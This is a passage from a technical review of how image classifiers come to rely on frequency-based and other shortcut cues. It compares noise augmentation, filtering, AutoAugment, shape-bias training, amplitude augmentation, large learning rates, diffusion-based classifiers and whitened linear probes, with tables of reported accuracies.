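Suppressing one cue can strengthen another. Suppose a coarse cue and a fine cue each equal the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with variance 0.5, measured relative to the cue's own size. The best linear predictor gives each cue a weight of 0.4. If the coarse cue has amplitude 1 and the fine cue 0.1, adding noise with variance 0.045 at every frequency during training raises the relative noise variance to 0.545 for the coarse cue and 5 for the fine cue. The best weights become 0.60 for the coarse cue and 0.07 for the fine one, so fog that disturbs the coarse cue changes the output about 50% more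 than before.

### Fog that noise can't imitate

To test whether sensitivity to low-frequency waves causes the failure on fog, Yin and colleagues trained a network on images with added noise that had the same average spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. Sensitivity to individual waves therefore can't fully explain the failure. Fog also reduces contrast, which added noise doesn't reproduce.

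Yin and colleagues got a clearer result on ImageNet by filtering the images. They trained one ResNet-50 on low-pass images and another on high-pass images, and applied the same filters in testing. As they define it, the high-pass filter removes only the overall brightness and the waves that vary only horizontally or only vertically.

| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
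|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast change | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Each filter helped with some corruptions and hurt with others. Part of each gain probably comes from the filter removing some of the corruption. The losses are better evidence that reliance shifted, because a low-pass filter can't add fog to an image. But the high-pass result didn't carry over to CIFAR-10, where that filter lowered accuracy on all 15 corruptions, with a 2-point drop on fog.

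AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of transformations to the training images, avoided most of this trade-off. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them, and it still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10. However, its heat map showed some frequencies at which the network was less robust than an ordinary one.

These experiments are seven years old and used only two CNN designs. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) replaced the heat map with a measure based on the Fourier transform of the network's gradient with respect to the image. They found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. Adding a penalty that changed these sensitivities improved accuracy in robustness tests.

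Later work also found limits to how far the 2019 results generalise. In Gavrikov and Keuper's comparison, reliance on low frequencies did not predict accuracy on corrupted images. Adversarial training also doesn't always push a network towards coarse structure. Bai and colleagues used a mild form of it to improve a vision transformer's accuracy on high-pass filtered images.

### Crops, colours and blur

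Hermann and colleagues changed ordinary features of training and measured how often a ResNet-50 chose shape over texture in the hybrid pictures. Standard training uses random crops as small as 8% of the picture. Crops this small often cut off the object's outline but keep its texture. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
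|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion added | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

These changes also improved the network's shape recognition, whereas using larger patches in a transformer did not. By the end, the network identified the shape in 38.3% of the pictures, up from 11.7%.

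Most of the improvement on sketches came from colour distortion, which was added before any change that targeted fine detail. Blur and noise together added only 1.7 points. The changes made after colour distortion more than doubled the shape bias but raised sketch accuracy by just 2.4 points, so a stronger preference for shape doesn't guarantee much better sketch recognition. Hermann and colleagues didn't measure which image frequencies the networks used.

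Architecture had a smaller effect. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods lowered the shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Four CNNs trained with standard random crops had shape biases from 11.2% to 28.2%. That 17-point range is substantial but much smaller than the 43 points gained in the table.

A network can also contain shape information that it doesn't use. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and these classifiers identified shape in 77.9% of the pictures and texture in 65.6%. Changing only how the final layer uses these features might therefore change the network's answers.

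### Disrupting the frequencies a network relies on

He and colleagues used the theory of Pinson and colleagues, in which linear CNNs learn the dominant frequencies in a dataset first. They reasoned that constantly changing which frequencies dominate would make any one set hard to rely on. Their method alters the strengths of waves in the training images but keeps their phases, which largely preserves the positions of edges. It has two parts:

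1. Adversarial Amplitude Uncertainty Augmentation (AAUA) selects a low-frequency region of random size and shifts the mean and spread of its amplitudes in the direction that increases the network's loss. The size of the shift depends on how much these statistics vary among the images in the batch.
2. Adversarial Amplitude Dropout (AAD) estimates how strongly the loss depends on each frequency and deletes the most influential ones with the highest probability. (As printed, the formula would never delete anything, presumably because of a misprint.)

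An additional loss term encourages the network to give the same answer for the original and altered images.

The method raised accuracy on domain generalisation, in which a network is trained on one or more kinds of image and tested on others. The PACS benchmark, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When networks were trained on only one of these, accuracy rose from 46.1% with ordinary training to 67.9% with the method. It also rose from 49.3% to 81.4% on a benchmark of digits from several collections, and from 54.1% to 78.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

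The new method's scores are closer to those of other methods. The best earlier results were 80.1% on digits and 77.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10, and one earlier method beat the new one on PACS, scoring 70.4%. He and colleagues also tested how well the method recognized the same person across two collections of camera images. Mean average precision rose from 27.9% to 33.8% in one direction and from 25.0% to 34.2% in the other.

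They measured frequency shortcuts with the 5% filters from the ten-class ImageNet experiments, averaging the results over all classes:

| Training of ResNet-18 | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| AugMix | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| AAUA only | 26.5% | 6.8% |
| AAD only | 28.0% | 8.3% |
| AAUA and AAD | 21.2% | 3.0% |

He et al. conclude that either part alone increases the use of shortcuts. Their conclusion rests on the higher false-positive rate, since the true-positive rate fell slightly in both cases. They attribute the result for AAUA to the network shifting towards high frequencies, which AAUA leaves unchanged. This is plausible, but averages over classes don't show which frequencies the network switched to. The measurement may also miss shortcuts if, like the original test, it ranks frequencies by removing them one at a time.

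### Large training steps

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) reduced reliance on shortcuts by increasing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They argue that a network usually learns the shortcut first, and that large steps then make its outputs grow quickly. In their account, this makes the network confidently wrong on examples that don't fit the shortcut, and the errors on those examples dominate the next updates.

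The earlier calculation with the logistic loss shows this effect. Suppose 10% of the examples are exceptions and the network uses only the shortcut. At a margin of about 2.2, the ordinary examples together push on the shortcut as hard as the exceptions do, in the opposite direction. If large steps increase the margin to 5, each exception pushes with a strength of 0.993 and each ordinary example with only 0.007, so the exceptions supply 94% of the total push.

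Barsbey and colleagues tested different learning rates on artificial patterns, composite pictures, coloured digits, Waterbirds, CelebA, CIFAR and ImageNet. Robustness generally improved with the learning rate until training became unstable. Their main plots rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the effect's direction but not its size in accuracy points. Across training runs, accuracy on data without the spurious correlation rose with the largest share of the loss that came from exceptions to that correlation. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate could affect both quantities separately.

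Maps of which pixels influenced the answer suggested that networks trained with large learning rates focused more on outlines and less on backgrounds or surface texture. The study didn't measure image frequency, and because a sharp outline contains both low and high frequencies, these maps can't show a move towards either end of the spectrum.

### Modelling the whole image

An ordinary classifier can stop learning once a few cues predict the label. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) instead trained a model of what images in each class look like. They used diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from images. To classify an image, they added noise to it, had the model predict that noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. The model has to learn the core features as well as the spurious ones because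 both help it reconstruct the image.

The table compares this method with ordinary training on four image benchmarks. Camelyon contains tissue slides, and its training and test slides come from different hospitals. FMoW contains satellite images. The Camelyon row gives accuracy at the new hospital, and the other rows give worst-group accuracy.

| Benchmark | Ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
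|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The generative classifier gained most on Waterbirds, but CelebA provides stronger evidence that it avoids shortcuts. On Waterbirds, the classifier was also better on ordinary images, at 96.8% against 88.8%, and its worst-group accuracy was about what this improvement would predict. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose while ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 92.4% to 91.2%. However, balancing the classes in ordinary training gave almost the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 68.9%.

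These benchmark results don't separate image frequencies. Li and colleagues mention earlier findings that large generative models rely more on shape, but note that extra training data or the noise used in diffusion could be responsible. Noise obscures fine detail first, so the model often has to work from coarse structure. Modelling the whole image might therefore reduce reliance on grain while still letting the model use a water background as a cue.

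### Giving faint features equal weight

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, changed only the last step. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the features that a fixed network produces. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of those features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, then training favours a small value of

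$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

For the same rescaled weight, the penalty is 100 times as large for a direction with variance 0.01 as for one with variance 1, so the classifier tends to use the directions with the highest variance. Whitening removes this tendency by rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, and it requires no information about the spurious cue.

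Holstege and colleagues found that whitening a ResNet-50's features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points. Whitening also helped on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. After whitening, the classifier relied more on feature directions that originally had lower variance. The researchers didn't measure image frequency, and a high-variance direction can represent either coarse structure or a strongly amplified texture.

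Whitening helps if the spurious cue produces stronger features than the core one. If the spurious cue is a camera trace that the network represents only faintly, whitening could make the trace easier to use. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the strong features are the spurious ones.

### Which cues to suppress

Suppressing one frequency band often makes a network rely more on another that still predicts the label. Training with noise made fog reduce networks' accuracy more, similar to how AugMix moved a shortcut from one class to another. Networks improved more broadly when training disrupted several kinds of cue, as AutoAugment does and as the two parts of He and colleagues' method do when combined.

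The right change therefore depends on which cues will stay stable where people use the classifier. For a street camera that must work in fog, outlines may be more reliable than overall brightness, so removing the average brightness would be better than training with pixel noise. For a camera that produces grainy pictures at night, training with noise makes more sense. Tissue slides from a new hospital may differ in both stain colour and scanner traces, so suppressing only the fine traces could leave the classifier more dependent on the stain.
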